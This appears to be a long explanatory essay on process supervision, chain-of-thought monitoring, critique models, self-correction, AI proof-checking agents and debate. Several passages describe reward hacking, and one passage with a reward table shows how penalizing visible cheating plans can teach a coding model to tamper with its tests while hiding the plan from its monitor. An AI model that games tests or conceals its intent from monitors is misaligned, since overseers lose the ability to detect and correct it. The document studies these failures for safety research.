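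The alignment tax also depends on what one counts. Jan Leike's definition includes development costs as well as lost performance. Final answers to MATH problems can be checked automatically at almost no cost, whereas process supervision took hundreds of thousands of human judgments. In mathematics, process supervision therefore improved performance (a negative tax) but cost more to develop (a positive one). Lightman and colleagues argued that the difference in cost would shrink on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because a person would then have to look for the first mistake anyway.

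### Automatic step labels

Within months, other researchers had removed the human labelers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued that the expense of human labels was holding back process reward models. They wanted to improve mathematical reasoning, and several of them worked at DeepSeek.

Math-Shepherd labels a step by testing where it leads. A second language model starts from that step and finishes the solution eight times. If any of the eight attempts reaches the known answer, the step counts as good. The researchers also considered a graded version, in which the label is the share of attempts that succeed:

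$$y = \frac{\text{number of continuations with the right answer}}{\text{number of continuations}}$$

If two of the eight continuations succeed, the simple label is 1 and the graded label is 0.25.

Shao and colleagues used the simple labels both to select answers and to train models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded individual steps improved the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training it with an outcome reward model gave 81.8% and 31.3%. Unlike OpenAI's experiment, this one tested rewarding a model for its steps, and it showed a modest gain.

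But the automatic labels changed what the method rewards. In the safety argument, a good step is one that people understand and endorse, whereas Math-Shepherd labels a step good if a model can still get the right answer from it. This is feedback on results, although it is calculated for each step. A false statement can be labeled good if a later step happens to correct it, and a sound step on a hard problem can be labeled bad if all eight continuations go wrong.

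Automatic labels were good enough to raise accuracy, but they were much worse than human labels for training models to find wrong steps, which is what Ought and DeepMind had cared about. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels scored 28.9 out of 100, while one trained from the same starting model on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5.

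### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and listed them among its "unsuccessful attempts". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning. A written proof may have numbered lines, but a long exploratory chain of thought has no natural divisions.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be accurate enough, and human labels do not scale.
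- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes more computation and complicates the rest of the training.

The researchers still found process reward models good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but rejected them for large-scale reinforcement learning because the benefits were small compared with the extra computation. They also noted that their failure did not prove the approach could never work.

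DeepSeek used a simple alternative to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The model's accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Ought, by contrast, had wanted systems to follow methods that people understand.

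R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and found that this slightly reduced performance. Readable reasoning therefore had a small alignment tax. In the same project, DeepSeek had found that step-by-step rewards did not help enough to justify the extra computation. This is good evidence for the incentives explanation. OpenAI had presented process supervision as both safer and better, and DeepSeek, a competitor, dropped it after finding that it no longer improved results enough.

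### The return of step rewards

Researchers soon returned to process reward models because, with DeepSeek's kind of reward, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured how often this happens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and on 82.9% of a harder set. After one pass through the training data, these figures had fallen only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

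Newer methods try to get information from individual steps without making the reward easy to exploit. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of all the rewards that follow it. For example, a solution might have three reasonable opening remarks, scored 1 each, and then a wrong calculation, scored −1.

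| Step | Score | Credit when later scores are added up | Credit when only the worst score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First remark | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Second remark | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Third remark | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong calculation | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Adding up the steps' scores encourages opening remarks and discourages calculation. In the experiments, models trained this way learned to write preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the worst step's score to that step and every step before it. Training with their reward model, which had learned from OpenAI's human labels, then matched the results of training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps, while adding up the scores made training collapse almost immediately. The best results came from also checking the final answer for a tenth of the training data, which further reduced reward hacking.

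A more cautious approach uses the reward model only to find the first mistake. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, this correct opening made up about a third of the solution. They gave it a partial reward and penalized only what came after it. In a preliminary test on 30 competition problems, the model solved eight that it had failed in all 32 attempts when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. OpenAI's labelers had also identified the first mistake in 2023. Liu and colleagues kept that part of process supervision but did not treat every step's score as something to maximize.

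VeriGate restricts the reward model further. It uses ordinary checks of the final answer when some attempts succeed and others fail, and uses step scores only when all attempts fail. Agrawal and colleagues report that this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. When they trained directly on combined step scores, those scores rose but the number of correct answers did not, which is the reward hacking DeepSeek had described.

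The three methods address DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking better than its objection about scale. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems, whereas DeepSeek's largest gains from reinforcement learning came with much larger models.

Assigning credit to individual steps is harder with AI agents, since one task may involve dozens of searches, commands and messages before anyone can judge the result. Fan and colleagues trained models to judge individual steps in both mathematics and agent tasks. Their judge writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the whole attempt succeeded, but its reward depends only on that prediction. On ProcessBench, a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.2, compared with 56.5 for the reward model trained on human step labels. Agent tasks were harder, and the same judge identified the first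 wrong action in only 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7% before training.

Fan and colleagues also worked out when learning from results should teach a model to judge steps. Their bound on how much the judge's reasoning reveals about the correctness of the steps is

$$\text{information about steps} \geq U - E - L$$

$U$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge reasons, $E$ is the uncertainty associated with the judge's errors, and $L$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the correct steps are known. Each is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If $U$ is 1 and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, $E$ is about 0.47. In mathematics, correct steps almost guarantee a correct answer, so $L$ might be 0.1, which makes the bound 0.43 bits. If $L$ were 0.6, the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

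This makes the warning from Uesato and colleagues more precise. A model can learn from results to recognize good reasoning when good reasoning and good results go together. The safety argument for process supervision was about cases where a model gets good results without good reasoning, such as an assistant that earns high ratings through manipulation.

### Why safety researchers came to favor leaving the reasoning alone

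Chain of thought reversed the usual pattern, because it began as a capability method and later became a safety method. Researchers found in 2022 that language models did better on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks when they wrote out intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning later made those steps much longer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems that think in human language offer a "unique opportunity" for safety, because people or other models can read the reasoning for signs that a system intends to misbehave.

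The advice about rewarding the reasoning also changed. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. An OpenAI study from the same year warned that penalizing models for "bad thoughts" can teach them to hide their intent.

Suppose a coding model gets a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests. It passes 30% of the time when it works honestly, but it can always pass by tampering with the tests. Developers add a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and subtracts 2 from the reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat.

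| Behavior | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with the plan written down | 1 | −1 |
| Cheating, with no mention of the plan | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating earns the most. Training could therefore remove the evidence of cheating while the cheating continues. Without the penalty, training still rewards cheating but doesn't reward hiding the plan, and developers who find the plan can fix the tests or stop the model.

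The older argument assumed that a system's written steps produce its answer. This was true of Ought's plan, in which a task passed through separate components with roles that people could understand. A modern language model does most of its computation inside one large network, and the text it produces may not reflect that computation. Uesato and colleagues pointed this out in 2022 and thought it especially important wherever a model might be deceptive. Rewarding the text therefore improves the text but may not improve the reasoning that drives the model's behavior.

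Step rewards are less dangerous in mathematics, where a model gains little from hiding a wrong step because the mistake usually spoils the answer anyway. The risk is greatest where hiding a step would raise the reward, including cases of the manipulation and tampering that process supervision was supposed to prevent.

R1's training mixed the two approaches. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well. DeepSeek wanted to catch harmful content wherever it appeared, which is sensible for a product that shows users its reasoning. But training on a reward that covers the reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative to a monitor.

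### Monitoring in 2026

OpenAI's case that its models are safe relies partly on monitoring their chains of thought, and the company grew more pessimistic about the prospects for such monitoring over the year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning. The company found this reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning will have trouble keeping a plan out of it.

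By November, OpenAI had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs, which OpenAI calls imperfect measures: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Most of these are ordinary ways of making models better, so developers can weaken monitoring even if they never penalize a model for the content of its reasoning.

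OpenAI's Astra model caused a dispute over visible reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers said the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes the technique as "recurrent depth", which generally means running a model's internal layers repeatedly before it produces the next word, so it can do more computation without writing more. Chain of thought became available to safety researchers because it improved performance, and developers have a reason to move away from it if unwritten reasoning performs better.

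Tests outside the company support the same conclusion. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. Developers typically use one advanced model to review another's actions and reasoning, so a monitor could still catch a harmful action if the reasoning didn't reveal it. But the reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it.

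In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a stage of post-training that rewards the chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad thoughts, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. Unlike process supervision, which rewarded reasoning for being correct or acceptable to people, this method rewards reasoning for matching what the model goes on to do, even when its developers would want to stop that behavior.

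## Critique models and self-critique

A process reward model can mark a step as wrong, but its score doesn't explain the mistake. A critique model gives a written explanation of the flaw, which a person can check even if they would never have found the error alone. OpenAI developed critique models to help people supervise AI. But a developer can also use the criticism to improve answers automatically, by feeding it back to the model that wrote the answer and asking for a revision. By 2026, research agents that criticize and revise their own proofs were solving open problems in mathematics.

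### Helping people find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) presented critiques as a first step towards scalable oversight, intended to make RLHF less dependent on what people notice unaided. They based this plan on the assumption that confirming a bug is easier than finding it.

The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text. In one example, a model described the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. A critique objected that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft. Labelers wrote examples of every stage of this process, and the researchers trained a single model to imitate all of them:

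| Task | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Question | Answer |
| Judging | Question and answer | Whether the answer has flaws |
| Critiquing | Question and answer | A flaw, described in words |
| Judging critiques | Question, answer and critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful |
| Refining | Question and answer, with or without a critique | A better answer |

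Saunders and colleagues had a safety reason for training one model on all the tasks. A critic that knew less than the writer could miss mistakes that the writer could recognize. They expected a jointly trained critic to know about any mistake the writer knew about.

They then asked labelers to list as many flaws as they could in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws in about the same time, and criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

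Labelers could have listed more flaws with help only because they were accepting bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, then asked these writers whether the labelers had found it. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The help therefore did lead labelers to find more real flaws, but they still missed more than half of the planted ones, in a task that took people about ten minutes.

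### The generator-discriminator-critique gap

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues proposed measuring this by comparing a model's ability to generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them. They measure each ability by the quality of the resulting answers. For generation, the score is the average quality of one answer. For discrimination, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it judges better. For critiquing, it also writes two, but keeps the one with the less serious flaw, counting only flaws that a person confirms.

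Suppose a model answers correctly half the time. Two independent answers will both be right 25% of the time, and exactly one will be right 50% of the time. If the model picks the right one in these mixed cases with probability $q$, its accuracy is

$$0.25 + 0.5q$$

A discriminator with $q = 0.8$ gets 65%, and critiques with $q = 0.6$ get 55%, so the discriminator is 15 points ahead of the generator and 10 points ahead of the critiques. The 10-point gap represents flaws that the model can detect but does not explain.

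In the experiments, discriminators did better than critiques on summaries and a logic puzzle, but worse on addition and a reading test. The gap on summaries did not shrink as models got larger. Part of this gap may be harmless, since a discriminator could recognize a careless labeler's writing style without knowing what was wrong with the summary. But the gap is a problem for human supervision because people can check only the flaws that a model states. It matters much less to a developer who just wants better answers, since best-of-N selection needs only a score.

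The same 2022 paper had already used critiques to improve performance. Large models improved their own summaries by critiquing and rewriting them, while small models gained little or nothing. Critiques beat rewriting without them only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Even then, Saunders and colleagues found that writing eight new answers and keeping the best was about as good for a similar amount of computation, and that choosing among several rewrites made without critiques was possibly better.

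### CriticGPT

OpenAI's scalable oversight team next tried critiques on real ChatGPT training data, mostly Python code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors first added subtle bugs to ChatGPT-written code and described each one. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

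In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a directory such as "/safedir-old" would also pass.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for code with naturally occurring errors, and over 80% of the time for code with inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues thought some other people could surely beat the model.

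CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which involved no code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, so the comparison combines the effect of picking out suspicious answers with the effect of explaining their flaws.

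The main drawback was that CriticGPT also invented bugs. A critique with more complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much to favor long critiques. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With $\lambda = 0.3$ they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins.

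Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between found and invented bugs would produce the best training data, because finding out would take a separate round of RLHF for each setting. For the same reason, they did not test whether critiques lead to a better or safer final model. They warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. They also distinguished their work from self-correction, which uses critiques to improve a model's answers. They wrote that the aim of scalable oversight is to improve a human judge's ability to assess answers, not the capability of the model.

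### Self-correction and its failures

Self-correction became popular in 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model answers a question, comments on its answer and rewrites it, with no additional training. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an AI agent writes notes on its failed attempts and reads them before trying again. Both methods were meant to improve performance.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) asks why a model that can recognize its mistakes makes them in the first place. Models answered questions, then reviewed their answers and tried again up to twice. In one version, the program stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, as in the Reflexion experiments. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

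| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

Without the answer key, reviewing answers lowered every score. Using the key raised the scores, but this is weak evidence of self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options each. Suppose a program started with GPT-3.5's answers and, whenever the key marked one wrong, guessed randomly up to twice among the remaining options. It would fix half the errors and score about 88%, only slightly below what GPT-3.5 scored by reflecting on its mistakes.

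Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. A strong model also has little to gain from an unreliable review. GPT-4 began with 4.5% of its answers wrong, so if a review spoils 5% of the correct answers, it loses more than it could gain by fixing every mistake. (The GPT-4 results are rough, since they come from 200 questions per test.)

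Self-Refine had a different problem in one of its tests, which asked the model to write sentences using a list of given words. The feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. Self-correction raised the published score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put clear instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

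These results concern reasoning by models that had not been specially trained to review their work. Revision had worked better in Constitutional AI, where the flaw was harmful content visible in the answer itself. An error in a calculation may not be visible until someone redoes it.

In 2024 Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, a method for training models to correct their own answers. The model answers each question twice, and reinforcement learning rewards it using known answers. The simplest way to earn this reward is to give the best answer first and then repeat it, without learning to correct mistakes. To prevent this, SCoRe first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, then adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The trained models' second attempts were more accurate than their first without outside feedback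 during use, though training still depended on an answer key.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

A mathematical proof has no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to find flaws in proofs and used its judgments to train a model to write better proofs. Before this training, their model showed the weakness found in 2023. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

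The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a mark of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians marked an initial set of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its mark $s'$ came to theirs, $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Under this reward, a verifier could correctly give a flawed proof 0, justify the mark with a problem that did not exist, and still earn full reward. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed problems are real and whether they justify the mark. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct mark with an invented reason could earn nothing. The meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's marks stayed equally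 accurate. Some of this gain could come from analyses that the meta-verifier scored higher even though they were no better.

The proof writer had to produce a proof and then assess it in the same format as the verifier. Its reward, for output in the right format, was

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z, \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's mark for the proof and $R_Z$ is the reward for the self-assessment. In $R_{\text{score}}$, $s'$ is now the writer's mark for its own proof and $s$ is the verifier's. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for the explanation. The table covers the case where this score is perfect.

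| Verifier's mark | Writer's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that writes a worthless proof earns a reward of up to 0.24 if it grades the proof 0, and nothing if it declares the proof correct. A good proof earns far more, so the model does best by finding and fixing errors in the proof before it finishes.

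The reward favors honesty only when the verifier is right, though, because it rewards agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a writer that admits the flaw and marks its proof 0 gets 0.76, while one that says nothing about the flaw gets 1.00.

DeepSeek also reduced the need for human experts as training went on. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and repeated meta-verification checked the problems they reported. A proof got the lowest mark that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no check found a genuine problem. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely, and DeepSeek says they agreed well with expert judgments.

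The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians marked the proofs. These scores took a lot of test-time compute. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs, which helps anyone deciding whether to trust it.

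Almost every part of the system has a counterpart in OpenAI's 2022 project:

| Part | Saunders and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Summary | Proof |
| Judgment | Whether the summary has flaws | Mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Critique | Description of a flaw | List of problems in the proof |
| Check on the critique | Whether it is valid and helpful | Meta-verification |
| Revision | Summary rewritten using a critique | Proof rewritten over many rounds |
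| Training | Imitation of people | Reinforcement learning |
| Main use of critiques | Helping people find flaws | Producing better proofs |

Saunders and colleagues had even suggested training "critiquers of critiquers" as a next step. DeepSeek may have arrived at a similar design independently, because checking a verifier's critiques is an obvious remedy when it reports problems that don't exist. But DeepSeek's purpose was to make AI more capable at mathematics, and although people helped train the critic at first, its critiques were no longer meant for human readers.

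DeepSeek's verifier judges work that has no reference solution, so it is closer to the original safety problem than verifiers trained on answer keys are. But it was trained on proofs that experts could grade, so its success doesn't establish that the method would work where experts can't tell good work from bad.

### Research agents that write, check and revise

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) extended the same cycle from competitions to research with Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that generates, verifies and revises proofs in ordinary language. If its verifier finds that a proof needs only minor fixes, a reviser makes them and the verifier checks the proof again. Google DeepMind (2026) says that Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve a problem, and that this saved researchers time. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical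 Research*, reports that Aletheia solved four open problems from a collection of 700 posed by Paul Erdős and wrote a paper on arithmetic geometry without human intervention.

Later agents separate the writer from the critic more strictly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao et al., 2026) describes Rethlas, a system built on OpenAI models in which one agent writes a proof and another referees it. The writer can draw on its earlier attempts, but the referee starts each review afresh and sees only the proof and its references. Liu, who helped build Rethlas, explains that "authors believe their own proofs, and so do models". On one question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof in its ordinary web interface, while Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes.

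Larger systems run many such pairs at once. Danus coordinates several agents that share a collection of results accepted by a critic. One project accumulated 3,157 results, and the final theorem needed 499 of them. The critic's errors are dangerous because later results build on them. If each accepted result had an independent 0.1% chance of being false, a proof that used 499 of them would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one error. Liu notes as a limitation that Danus occasionally accepts false results.

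Pharos, its successor, used GPT-6 Astra to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, an already proven result in algebraic geometry, in about 20 hours without human help. Mathematicians who guided the same model through its web interface had failed to find one. Such comparisons show that the model could do more with the right system around it, but not how much of the improvement came from critique, because the agents also used more computation, searched the literature and divided the work. Their developers also chose which cases to report.

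### Where formal proof checkers take over

A critic that reads ordinary language can accept a convincing but false argument, whereas a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal language. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could referee.

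Some systems use model critics first and a proof checker afterwards. Rethlas used its own referee to correct its argument and found a proof that settled a 2014 question in commutative algebra. A second agent, Archon, then translated the proof into Lean and filled its gaps. Ju and colleagues point out that once Lean accepts a proof, people need to check only that the theorem and its definitions mean what was intended.

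Checking that a formal statement matches the original can be difficult. Suppose a conjecture claims that a single constant works for every network. A formal version that allows a different constant for each network may be trivial to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well AI systems translate statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all of its agent's translations were valid Lean, but only 57–62% kept the original meaning. The system therefore leaves the proof to Lean and uses model critics to compare the formal statement with the original text instead.

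Critics still have to judge whole proofs in areas that Lean's libraries don't cover. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already assessed. A critic that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten flawed ones. The two it missed presented false claims from unfamiliar mathematics in a careful, rigorous style. An agent that had to justify every step in writing caught all ten, but, as with CriticGPT, finding more real errors meant raising more false alarms. It failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs, in one case because it wouldn't assume a property that experts in the field take for granted.

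### Whether critique still helps people supervise

AI systems now produce mathematics faster than people can review it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and within days it withdrew three and revised fourteen. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) presents OSVerify, a system for deciding which proofs are worth an expert's time. One part searches for possible errors in the whole proof, then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another part decides whether each suspected error is real and serious. The system relies on the 2022 assumption that errors are easier to confirm than to find, but a model now does the confirming too.

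The aim is to reject as many flawed proofs as possible while losing very few good ones. If $p$ is the share of proofs that are valid, $t$ the share of flawed proofs the system rejects, and $f$ the share of valid proofs it wrongly rejects, the number of proofs an expert must read to find a valid one is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p(1-f)}$$

The table applies this formula to measured rejection rates, assuming that 5% of proofs are valid and that the system loses 5% of those. Each filter uses gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the researchers chose so that the problems would be hard for it.

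| Filter | Flawed competition proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid one | Flawed research proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Votes from repeated model judgments | 38.4% | 13.3 | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 3.1 | 62.3% | 8.5 |

Across all the tests, Nie and colleagues found that OSVerify reduced the number of flawed proofs left for experts by 46% compared with voting, or 57% with extra training. The research-level test included only 35 valid proofs, so a 5% limit on rejecting valid proofs allowed the filter to reject only one. The researchers also set the filter's strictness using proofs whose validity they already knew. In real use, people would have to estimate this setting from a small sample or from similar problems.

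OSVerify has also found errors that other reviewers missed. When the researchers ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions survived. Liu also describes a draft proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, in which OSVerify found an error and suggested a fix after twelve rounds of checking by other leading AI systems had found nothing.

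Critique still helps people supervise AI, at least in mathematics, but the kind of help has changed since 2022. Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues measured whether people noticed more flaws when they read critiques, while Nie and colleagues measured how many proofs people no longer had to read. Filtering proofs saves experts time but doesn't make them better at judging the ones that remain. Those may be harder to judge than average, because any flawed proofs among them have already got past the critic.

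OSVerify also makes AI more capable. As the critic inside Rethlas, it helped settle three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a major area of modern mathematics. This is strong evidence for the entanglement explanation, because a better critic both reduced the experts' workload and helped an agent prove new theorems. Incentives still affect which use gets more attention. An agent's developers can see right away whether a critic helps the agent solve more problems, whereas OpenAI found it too expensive to test whether CriticGPT's help led to a better-trained model.

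## Debate and prover-verifier games

A critique is useful only if its reader can tell whether it is right. Debate tries to address this by having a second model answer the critic, and the critic reply, until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Five years later, other researchers used the name "multiagent debate" for a method of improving accuracy in which copies of a model read each other's work and usually end up agreeing.

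### The 2018 proposal

In the simplest version of debate, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each model does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each player attacks only the point that matters most and loses if it has no reply, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, and a short debate can settle a question that involves a huge number of considerations.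 Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell which of two moves is better, but can count the score after two experts have played the game out.

Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to suggest how far debate could extend the range of problems a judge can handle. They replace the human judge with a fast but limited algorithm. Alone, the algorithm can solve only the easy problems in the class P. If a model supplies an answer and the algorithm checks it, together they can solve problems in NP, such as sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further reply extends the range. A debate that can grow longer with the size of the question reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

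Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after about 40 rounds only one number is left. The judge does nothing harder than addition until that point, then checks whether the number is prime. The argument assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they want to hear.

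Their experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each digit. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
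|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

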